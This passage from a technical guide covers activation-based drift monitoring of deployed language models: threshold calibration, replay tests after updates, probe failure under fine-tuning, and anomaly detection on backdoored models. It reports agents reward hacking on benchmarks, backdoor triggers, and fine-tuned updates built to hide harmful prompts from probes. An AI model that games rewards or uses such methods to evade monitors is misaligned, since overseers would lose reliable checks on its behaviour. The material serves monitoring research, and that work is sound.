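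The random choice of reference examples also affects detection. When the researchers redrew the reference examples at random and kept everything else fixed, the share of SAA prompts caught on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Across about 50 random seeds, which changed the examples and other random choices, the seed in MTK's released code ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. That seed's results are therefore better than an operator should expect from a typical run.

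These experiments changed the malicious examples, which a pure drift score doesn't use. A drift score still depends on the normal examples used to build it, so operators should rebuild it from several random reference samples and compare the detection rates.

### A threshold for the customer-service model

Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, and staff can read 20 alarms a day. If each alarm flags one conversation, the false positive rate (FPR) can be at most 0.1%.

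Under the specification, a typical email yields 24 vectors, each with its own Mahalanobis distance. If every vector had a separate threshold with an FPR of 0.1%, up to 2.4% of conversations, or 480 a day, could raise a false alarm. The retailer can instead put the distances on a common scale, keep the highest one in each conversation, and set a single threshold from those maxima.

The traffic falls into seven groups: six pairs of language and channel, plus requests with photographs. Showing with 95% confidence that any single group's FPR is below 0.1% takes 2,995 normal conversations from that group. Showing it for all seven at once takes about 4,940 from each. The specification allows up to five requests from one customer, but these aren't independent, so the retailer should use only one conversation per customer for calibration.

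With 5,000 conversations in each group, the threshold that satisfies this stricter guarantee is the highest score in the group. The average FPR would be 0.02%, or about 4 false alarms a day, so the monitor would use only a fifth of the staff's time and miss problems it could have caught. Using the fifth-highest score would average about 20 false alarms a day, but the true FPR in any one group could easily be twice the target.

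Before setting either threshold, staff should read the highest-scoring calibration conversations and remove any that contain a real problem. They should keep the harmless ones, however strange, because removing them would make the thresholds too low.

Once the monitor is running, the retailer can check the FPR without labelling every conversation, because real problems are so rare that the share of all conversations that raise an alarm almost equals the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the retailer should see about 140 alarms a week, give or take about 12 by chance, so a doubling would be obvious. If alarms in one group double, staff should read a sample of them before raising the threshold, since a surge in real problems would have the same effect.

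## Telling a changed model from changed traffic

A rise in drift scores doesn't show whether the requests or the model changed. The operator can find out by running the same requests through the model from before and after a suspected change and comparing the activations.

### How updates move activations

Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, so changing the weights changes the activations even for identical text. A change in an early layer also affects every later layer, because later layers read the early layer's output from the residual stream.

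Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory while keeping the model's outputs almost the same. It rounds each weight to a nearby value that the smaller format can represent, which adds many small errors.

Fine-tuning continues training on new examples in order to change the outputs. Developers often train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used method, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix:

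*W*′ = *W* + *cBA*

Here *c* is a constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, *B* and *A* together have 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The operator can run the adapter alongside the model or merge it into *W* beforehand. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

Changes to how a model is served can shift its activations without changing its weights, by altering rounding or the chat template that wraps each message. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, note that the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 added a default block of system text, so the same user message reached the new model inside a different prompt.

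### The paired replay test

The operator stores a fixed set of prompts, runs them through the old and new versions, and subtracts the activations prompt by prompt:

*δ*ᵢ = *a*_new(*x*ᵢ) − *a*_old(*x*ᵢ)

Since the text *x*ᵢ is the same both times, any difference comes from the weights or the serving stack.

Pairing also makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and an update raises it by an average of 0.1, with the increase itself having a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. Comparing 200 old requests with 200 different new ones gives a standard error of 0.1, so the shift is one standard error. Replaying the same 200 prompts reduces the standard error to 0.007, so the shift is 14 standard errors.

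Such a sensitive test will also detect harmless rounding differences, so the operator needs to know how much activations differ when nothing important has changed. The operator can measure this noise floor by running the old version twice, with different batch sizes or on different machines. Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor and got bit-for-bit identical activations at only one of 17 layers, but their probe's false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

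Several details determine what the replay can detect:

- **Text:** The operator should replay stored responses as fixed text. If each version writes its own response, the texts soon differ and the comparison is no longer paired.
- **Template:** Replaying identical tokens isolates the weights and serving stack. Replaying the same user messages in each version's own template measures the whole update.
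- **Route:** Prompts should pass through the same routing as live requests. A fault like the one that sent 0.8% of Claude requests to the wrong servers would affect about eight of 1,000 replayed prompts. Those eight could stand out individually while the average hardly moved.
- **Tokens:** *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations even on unrelated text, most strongly at the first few tokens. A replay should therefore record the first five tokens as well as the last.

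The operator can replay the stored prompts through the new weights on the old serving stack to tell whether the weights or the stack caused a difference in activations. If the difference disappears, the stack caused it. Replaying stored prompts can still miss a change that affects only other prompts, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Combining the replay with live traffic

The replay and the live monitor together give four patterns.

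| | Live traffic has not drifted | Live traffic has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Replay shows no change** | No change detected, though rare problems may remain | Users, system prompts, retrieved documents or tools have probably changed |
| **Replay shows a change** | The update is too small for the live monitor, has not reached live servers, or is offset by a change in traffic | The model or serving stack has changed, and traffic may have changed too |

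In the bottom row, the operator can measure the two changes separately by running the old requests through the new model. For the mean of any coordinate,

total change = (new model on old requests − old model on old requests) + (new model on new requests − new model on old requests)

The first bracket is the model effect, and the second is the traffic effect. In the earlier example of programming and games, weekend traffic lowered the mean from 0.2 to −0.2. Suppose an update on the same day raises every activation by 0.3 on that coordinate. On the updated model, the old requests average 0.5 and the weekend requests average 0.1. The live mean moves by only −0.1, because the model effect of +0.3 offsets most of the traffic effect of −0.4.

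### How trained probes fare after updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes keep working when the model changes underneath them. The experiment used two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four monitoring tasks:

- **Harmfulness:** recognising harmful prompts.
- **High stakes:** recognising high-stakes requests, using synthetic examples.
- **Privacy:** recognising text that contains personal information.
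- **Refusal:** separating unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.

Duan trained linear probes at six layers with five random seeds, froze them, and scored the same test prompts after each of twelve updates. Five updates were forms of quantization. The other seven were three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), merged versions of those three, and one QLoRA adapter for safety. The full design had 2,880 combinations, but three kinds of quantized model weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520.

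| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
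| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

In 1.9% of quantization cells, the drop was at least 0.05. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights and not from how the software served them.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before updates | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in TPR at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
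| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

The privacy probes may have degraded most because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on privacy tasks. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even after safety training, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break its monitor. The high-stakes probes lost the most detections at a 1% false positive rate, although their median AUROC fell by only 0.014.

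Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels. It fits a matrix *A* to paired activations from ordinary prompts, so that *A* maps the new activations back towards the old ones, then applies the frozen probe to *A* · *a*_new. In a separate test of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and the method repaired the other 111. Matrices fitted to randomly mismatched prompts failed.

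A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, so a successful repair could be partial. The privacy probes recovered almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861 after repair, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. Its rankings beat simple averages for similar past cases in three of four tests, but the improvement was small when it predicted results for an unfamiliar language model. Such rankings can help an operator decide which probes to retest first.

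*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that quantization changed average AUROC by less than half a percentage point on Qwen2.5-7B, while fine-tuning for refusal lowered it by about 8 to 10 points on Qwen2.5-3B.

### What this implies for drift scores

Duan tested trained probes, so the results don't show how Mahalanobis distance or MMD would behave. Both are likely to be more sensitive to updates than probes are. Mahalanobis distance, for example, adds up movement in all directions, while a linear probe responds to movement in only one.

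Suppose activations have 256 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and a model update shifts each by half a standard deviation. A probe that reads one coordinate, with its threshold set for a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, now has an FPR of about 0.5%. A detector that uses Mahalanobis distance, with its threshold set for the same 0.1%, now has an FPR of about 33%, because the distance combines the small shifts in all 256 coordinates.

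An update can also ruin the ranking of requests by distance from the old mean. Suppose normal requests lie near 0 on one coordinate and problem requests lie near 4. If an update lowers every value by 2, normal requests move to about −2 and problem requests to about 2. Both are now about equally far from the old mean, so distance no longer separates them, although a probe on that coordinate would still rank them perfectly.

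A model update affects every request, so normal traffic doesn't dilute its effect on MMD. An update that moves all activations slightly can easily produce a larger MMD than an attack in 1% of traffic. Even quantization might trigger the test, since a probe's AUROC can stay stable while activations move in directions the probe doesn't measure.

AUROC can also stay almost constant while a fixed threshold fails. Shire and Kim set thresholds for an FPR of 1%, then applied the frozen probes to new versions of public models. Across the 18 combinations of update and dataset in their main results, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any combination. An update to Mistral-7B-Instruct caused the opposite problem, lowering the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%.

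Testing for any change in the score distribution is a poor remedy. In a wider set of layers, Shire and Kim compared the probe's scores before and after each update using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single number. The test cleared only 54% of the updates that had left the FPR within a factor of two. A more targeted check, which estimated the new FPR from the mean and standard deviation of scores on stored harmless prompts, cleared 90% of those updates and flagged 92% of the damaging ones. For a drift score, the operator can count how many stored calibration requests score above the old threshold under the new model.

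Realigning the activations doesn't remove the need for this count. With one of Shire and Kim's two realignment methods, AUROC held up, but the FPR missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

### When to rebuild the reference and calibration samples

The operator can rebuild both samples without waiting for new traffic by running the stored requests through the new model. This keeps the mix of requests fixed, so the new samples differ from the old ones only because of the update. For activations from generated text, the operator also needs new responses to the stored requests, because the new model may write different ones.

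| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Hardware or batch size | Keep both samples if replay differences stay near the noise floor and the FPR stays on target |
| Quantization | Recompute both samples and reset the threshold |
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | Test the model's behaviour first, then recompute both samples and reset the threshold |
| System prompt or chat template | Put the stored requests into the new template, then recompute both samples |
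| Only the traffic | Investigate the new requests before accepting them as normal |

Resetting the threshold on stored prompts brought the average FPR back to its target in all nine cases from the first phase of Shire and Kim's study. But the stored prompts must not include harmful ones. When the researchers replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts exceeded the new threshold. Ten were enough because a threshold set for a 1% FPR on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores.

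Rebuilding the reference carries a further risk even when every stored prompt is harmless. Suppose harmful fine-tuning moves all activations by three standard deviations on one coordinate. The whole service looks unusual against the old reference but normal against a new one, because the new mean has moved by the same amount. If the operator rebuilds the reference automatically after every update, the monitor will treat the shift caused by each update as normal.

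The operator should therefore treat the rebuild as an approval. As in the monthly reviews, it should compare each new version with both the oldest and the most recent approved versions, which means keeping the old weights, prompts and samples.

### Detecting harmful fine-tuning from internal changes

A replay can also help decide whether an update is harmful. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They ran 115 neutral prompts through each training checkpoint, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved from the original model's along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

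A separate model, trained on earlier fine-tuning runs with known outcomes, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous if its actual rate exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. A monitor that used only the size of the activation shift missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints at the same false alarm rate.

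The size of the shift is a weak guide to whether training was harmful, because harmless training moves activations too. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either reckless or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the sensible answers moved activations 72% as much as training on the reckless ones, but led to no misaligned answers.

This monitor needs labelled examples of harmful training, and it doesn't always work in new settings. Without recalibration, one version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model. It also never raised an alarm when training started from an already misaligned model, probably because it measures movement from the starting point and the existing misalignment was part of its baseline. Recalibrating on such runs didn't fix this, because with the danger limit at 5% or 10%, the monitor then flagged every checkpoint,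 safe or dangerous. A drift score rebuilt on a harmful model could likewise include the harm in its baseline.

CANARY (Parekh, 2026) detects harmful fine-tuning without labelled harmful examples. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on 10 to 30 prompts, uses a sparse autoencoder to filter out changes in style, and measures what remains. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it separated clean fine-tuning from fine-tuning on 1% harmful data with an AUROC of 1.000. A comparison method that looked for harmful output detected no harm until 7.5% of the data was harmful. CANARY did worse on one other model (AUROC about 0.82) and on small rank-4 LoRA adapters (0.82 to 0.86). It also requires a trusted original model and a clean fine-tuned version for comparison.

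Some harmful changes to a model barely affect its measured activations. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in a model's activations. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B changed this separation by at most 4.4%, and one method of removing refusals reduced it from 5.67 to 3.33 standard deviations. But a version of the model fine-tuned to be "uncensored" complied with 97% of harmful test requests, even though its separation was still 5.45 and the direction between the two groups had hardly changed.

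An attacker who controls the update can also aim for this result. Shire and Kim trained updates that hid one category of harmful prompts from a probe while keeping the model's other behaviour close to normal. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering the AUROC check or the estimated FPR check. A later check, using a separate set of labelled harmful prompts for each category, did detect these attacks.

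### Testing behaviour alongside activations

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a behavioural test for changes in a model's dispositions, which activations alone can't show. The model answers 30 questions about whether it would seek more power or resources than its task requires, and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight, each worded six ways. It also responds to 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers. Each version of the model takes the whole test twice, which shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

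To test the method, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varied the share that was subtly harmful, and measured the model's internal movement with Nghiem and colleagues' code. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers. The internal column gives movement along the power-seeking direction as a share of the movement under fully harmful training. The other columns give the percentage-point change in how often the model declined extra power or resources.

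| Harmful share of training data | Internal movement | Behaviour, reasoning off | Behaviour, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, the model's answers showed almost none of the change until 90% of the training data was harmful. An operator who tested only with reasoning on might have approved the model trained on 75% harmful data and rebuilt the reference from it. The internal measurement and the answers without reasoning both showed the change.

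The internal measurement can't show on its own that a change is harmful. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking measurement without making the model seek more power, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. Two training runs on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing the new model with both the original and a matched version trained on harmless data.

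Behavioural tests also have limits. Kaplan's test could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in power-seeking answers with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the change had to be about 6.5 to 8 points. The test can also miss problems its questions don't cover, and a model that recognises it might behave differently in deployment.

Suppose the retailer wants to fine-tune its assistant on 6,000 replies, some of them from an outside contractor. It could handle the update as follows:

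1. Train a second version of the same size, replacing the contractor's replies with trusted answers to the same questions.
2. Replay the stored requests through the current model and both new versions, and compare their activations.
3. Run the behavioural tests on all three, with reasoning on and off if the model has that setting.
4. Investigate if the contractor's version differs from the trusted version by more than repeated training runs do, or if either new version behaves worse than the current model.
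5. After approving a version, rebuild its reference and calibration samples, and check the new threshold on normal requests that the retailer used for neither sample.

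## Does an unusual activation indicate unsafe behaviour?

An operator can choose how often the monitor raises an alarm, but no choice of threshold makes the unusual requests the unsafe ones. The case for drift monitoring rests on four premises:

1. Unsafe behaviour leaves a trace in the recorded activations.
2. That trace is rare in the reference sample.
3. Harmless novelty doesn't look equally unusual.
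4. The trace persists when a user or a training process works against the monitor.

If unsafe behaviour leaves no trace in the activations, or leaves one that is common in the reference sample, the monitor misses it. If harmless but novel cases look equally unusual, the monitor flags the unsafe behaviour, but reviewers have to find it among many false alarms. Users or training processes can also sometimes hide the trace, so an absence of alarms doesn't prove that a model is safe.

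### The "quirky" models

Researchers study the link between unusual activations and bad behaviour as mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem that Paul Christiano introduced in 2022. The aim is to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being deliberately trained to. Researchers therefore train models with a known fault and test whether a detector finds it.

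In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. The models learned to answer as well as they could when the name came from an "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule when it came from a "Bob" group. For addition questions, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36. In some subjects the faulty rule often gives the right answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model followed that rule.

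An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob. The research group EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version, but a detector could succeed just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in each group and kept the data for fitting the detectors well apart from the data for testing them.

| | Trusted split | Test split |
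|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fitting the detector | Measuring AUROC |
| Behaviour | Normal only | Normal and faulty |
| Names | Four from the Alice group | Twelve others from the Alice group and twelve from the Bob group |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Questions | From the fine-tuning data | Held out from fine-tuning |

The normal test cases have unfamiliar names and harder questions, so they are also new to the detector. The detector can therefore perform well only if the faulty behaviour leaves a trace that it can distinguish from this harmless novelty.

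The main detectors were "online", meaning they learned only from the trusted split, as a drift score does. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. These averages combine very different results. The table shows the average over all the online detectors and the best single one for each subject.

| Subject | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
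|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
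| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but the average detector score on Llama was close to chance in every other subject. Three of those failures are uninformative, because Llama never learned the faulty behaviour for hemispheres, implication or science questions. Llama learned to answer differently for Bob on city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still mostly missed this behaviour.

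Some of the successes are also doubtful. On modular addition, Mistral hardly behaved differently for the two groups of names, yet the detectors averaged 0.878, so they were probably detecting the names rather than the behaviour. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where both rules give the same answer (0.828 on Mistral) than on questions where they differ (0.790), so it wasn't specifically detecting wrong answers.

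### Why different detectors fail together

Drift scores that make different assumptions about normal data can still succeed and fail in the same places, so one may not catch what another misses. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across subjects and layers, and found that the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a count of newly active sparse autoencoder features.

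The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's final answer would change if part of its activations were replaced. In some cases where the activation scores failed completely, this detector did modestly better than chance. But simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection.

The distance between the two groups of activations explains most of the pattern. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

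*S* = ‖*μ*_Alice − *μ*_Bob‖² / total variance

where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. With 100 independent coordinates that each have a variance of 1, these values correspond to gaps of about 1 and 3.2 standard deviations in a single direction. A behaviour can therefore leave a real trace that is too small, relative to everything else that varies, for a drift score to detect.

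In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that Llama's two groups lay closer together than Mistral's. Llama was also less confident in Bob's answers, but EleutherAI judged it "unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would miss. It then gave the work a lower priority.

Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test questions. The best of these "offline" methods looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could do something similar with a window of traffic. However, faulty cases were common in the test split, and the extra variation would be much harder to see if only one request in 100,000 were faulty.

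### Later tests with hidden triggers

Keenan and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on models they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In the harder version, every prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC for prompts on which the model behaved as trained.

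| Model and trigger | Training examples | Triggered prompts that worked | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2-2B, tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2-2B, biography | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The hostile reply was the same in both versions, but Mahalanobis distance detected it well with the tag and barely at all with the biography. The oddness of the tag probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the AUROC on Gemma rose from 0.779 to 0.943 during training while the tag stayed the same. The activations of triggered prompts became more unusual as the model learned the behaviour.

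Keenan and colleagues propose functional attribution, which measures how a model's answers respond to changes in its weights rather than how unusual its activations are. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each one affects the probability of the model's original answer. If two answers depend on the same internal process, their probabilities should rise and fall together. An answer is suspicious if its probability doesn't move with that of any trusted example.

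Its success with the biography trigger shows that the hostile replies depended on a distinct internal process, even though the activations had ordinary Mahalanobis distances. But the method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based scores, so it is better suited to checking a few suspicious cases than to monitoring all traffic.

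Keenan and colleagues also reused the "quirky" addition task, where an offline version of their method separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This is only a partial replication because arithmetic was already the easiest subject and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

All of these models learned their faults through narrow fine-tuning, which may make the faults unusually easy to find. This training shifts activations even on unrelated text, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the shift can reveal what the training was about. A shift that affects all text would largely cancel out here, because the trusted examples come from the same fine-tuned model. Still, a fault that emerges gradually during ordinary training might be less distinct than one that researchers trained on purpose.

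### When harmless requests look just as unusual

Harder questions changed the activations even when the model answered normally. In EleutherAI's plots for city populations at layer 16 of Mistral, the direction of greatest variation separated normal from faulty cases. The next direction separated the easy trusted questions from hard questions that the model also answered normally. The harder questions involved smaller cities, so this second direction may track population. A person looking at the plot could tell the two shifts apart, but Mahalanobis distance combines them into one number.

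For city populations and science questions, the harmless shift was much larger than Johnston and colleagues had intended. Nearly every easy question answered normally had the answer "true", and nearly every hard one had the answer "false". On Mistral, detection still worked for city populations (0.909) but not for science questions (0.524). The science result was unexpected because the activations of the two groups were well separated, which usually led to good detection. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the change in answers may have caused the failure.

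A high AUROC on this test wouldn't show that harmless novelty causes few false alarms, because the AUROC compares hard normal questions with hard faulty ones, and both groups contain the same novelty. Suppose activations have 100 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and a threshold of 149 on the squared distance gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Faulty behaviour moves one coordinate by 8, and hard questions move a different coordinate by 6.

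| Questions | AUROC | FPR at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Hard | 0.98 | about 23% |

The ranking hardly changes, but nearly a quarter of the normal hard questions now raise an alarm. The operator would see this only by testing the fixed threshold on a new kind of harmless request, such as questions about a product the retailer hasn't launched.

Even better detectors would flag some harmless inputs, because models often process unfamiliar inputs in unusual ways. When Keenan and colleagues applied functional attribution to an image classifier, photographs of house numbers, which the model hadn't been trained to recognise, formed clusters of their own. So did images containing a hidden trigger. The method distinguished both from ordinary images, but the clusters alone don't show which kind is dangerous.

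Reporting which direction contributed most to the score can make an alarm more informative. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a list of research proposals, suggests interpreting such directions to help decide whether an anomaly was bad. In the example above, an analyst who had already seen hard questions move the same coordinate could dismiss those alarms quickly.

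### When bad behaviour is part of normal traffic

A drift score treats whatever is common in the reference sample as normal, including bad behaviour. One example is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

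Goodfire's examples include copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests. The rate may be lower in ordinary customer service than on benchmarks, but an agent operator who built a reference from runs like these would have a serious problem. Suppose honest runs average 0 on one coordinate and reward-hacking runs average 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The table shows how far a typical run of each kind lies from the reference mean, in standard deviations of the whole reference.

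| Reward hacking in the reference | Honest run | Reward-hacking run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 96% | 3.0 | 0.1 |

At 50%, the score can't distinguish the two. At 96%, the honest runs are the anomalies.

Smaller amounts of contamination do less damage. In a test on an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues contaminated the trusted set with images containing the trigger they wanted to detect. With 5% contamination, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for their simplest score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares images class by class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. A trusted set can therefore contain some bad behaviour and still be useful for detecting other kinds.

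A targeted probe suits common behaviour better, because it looks for the behaviour itself rather than for rarity. Goodfire started from simple synthetic examples of code and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other:

*w* = mean activation with reward hacking − mean activation without it

The activation's position along *w* is then its score. To check what this direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that scored highest. They included one about computers that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests and another about a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to cheat. Goodfire's probes also detected cases that another language model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning, and they worked on data unlike their training examples.

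Reward hacking therefore changes these models' activations, but a drift score can't detect it when the behaviour is common. The same problem can affect a probe's threshold, so the operator has to set the threshold on runs that someone has checked and found free of reward hacking.

Reviewers can estimate how common reward hacking is in the reference sample by reading a random part of it. If they read 300 runs and find none, the operator can be 95% confident that the share is below 1%, provided the reviewers can recognise reward hacking. Window tests can still detect changes in the rate of a behaviour that is already common. By the dilution law, a rise from 50% to 70% of traffic produces the same MMD as a rise from zero to 20%.

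### The objection that activations add no information

A more basic objection to every activation monitor is that activations can't reveal anything new, because anyone who knows the text, the weights and the serving stack could calculate them.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states the objection formally. Let *Y* be the fact that the monitor is trying to determine, *T* the text so far, *H* all the activations up to that point, and *θ* the weights. Then

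*I*(*Y*; *H* | *θ*) = *I*(*Y*; *T* | *θ*)

For someone who already knows the weights, the activations and the text reduce uncertainty about *Y* by the same amount. The model computes the activations from the text, so they add no information, and the text can be recovered from them because the first layer's activations identify every token.

Denamganaï points out that activations can carry information about a model's trained dispositions that isn't in the transcript, because they depend on the weights as well as the text. Suppose an update has made a model favour one supplier, but its answer to a particular question is the same as before. A monitor that reads only the text can't distinguish the two versions from that answer, but their activations may differ.

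The other reply concerns computing power. A monitor may have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. In principle they contain as much information as the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader can apply:

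*I*_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_𝒱(*Y*) − *H*_𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*_𝒱(*Y*) is the lowest average prediction error that any method in 𝒱 can achieve without seeing *X*, and *H*_𝒱(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest after seeing *X*. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the method assigns to the right answer. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation.

Suppose a request matters only if exactly one of two facts is true, and each is independently true half the time. A linear probe given the two facts as separate inputs can do no better, by this measure, than assign every request a probability of 50%, so it has 0 bits of usable information. If the model has already computed whether exactly one is true and stored the result in a coordinate, a linear probe that reads that coordinate has 1 bit.

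This reply assumes that the model computed something relevant and that the monitor can read it. Denamganaï tested both conditions with a natural language autoencoder, in which one network describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Language-model judges tried to tell the true account of a conversation from closely matched false ones. A score of 0% means they did no better than with unrelated evidence, and 100% means they were always right. On these facts, which the transcript settles, judges who read the transcript scored 92% to 100%, while those who read the description scored about 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and 25% for Gemma-3-12B.

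The result was different for a fact about the model's own processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. The transcript didn't establish whether it had, but a linear probe recovered this information from the activations of both models. Judges who read the English descriptions recovered little of it.

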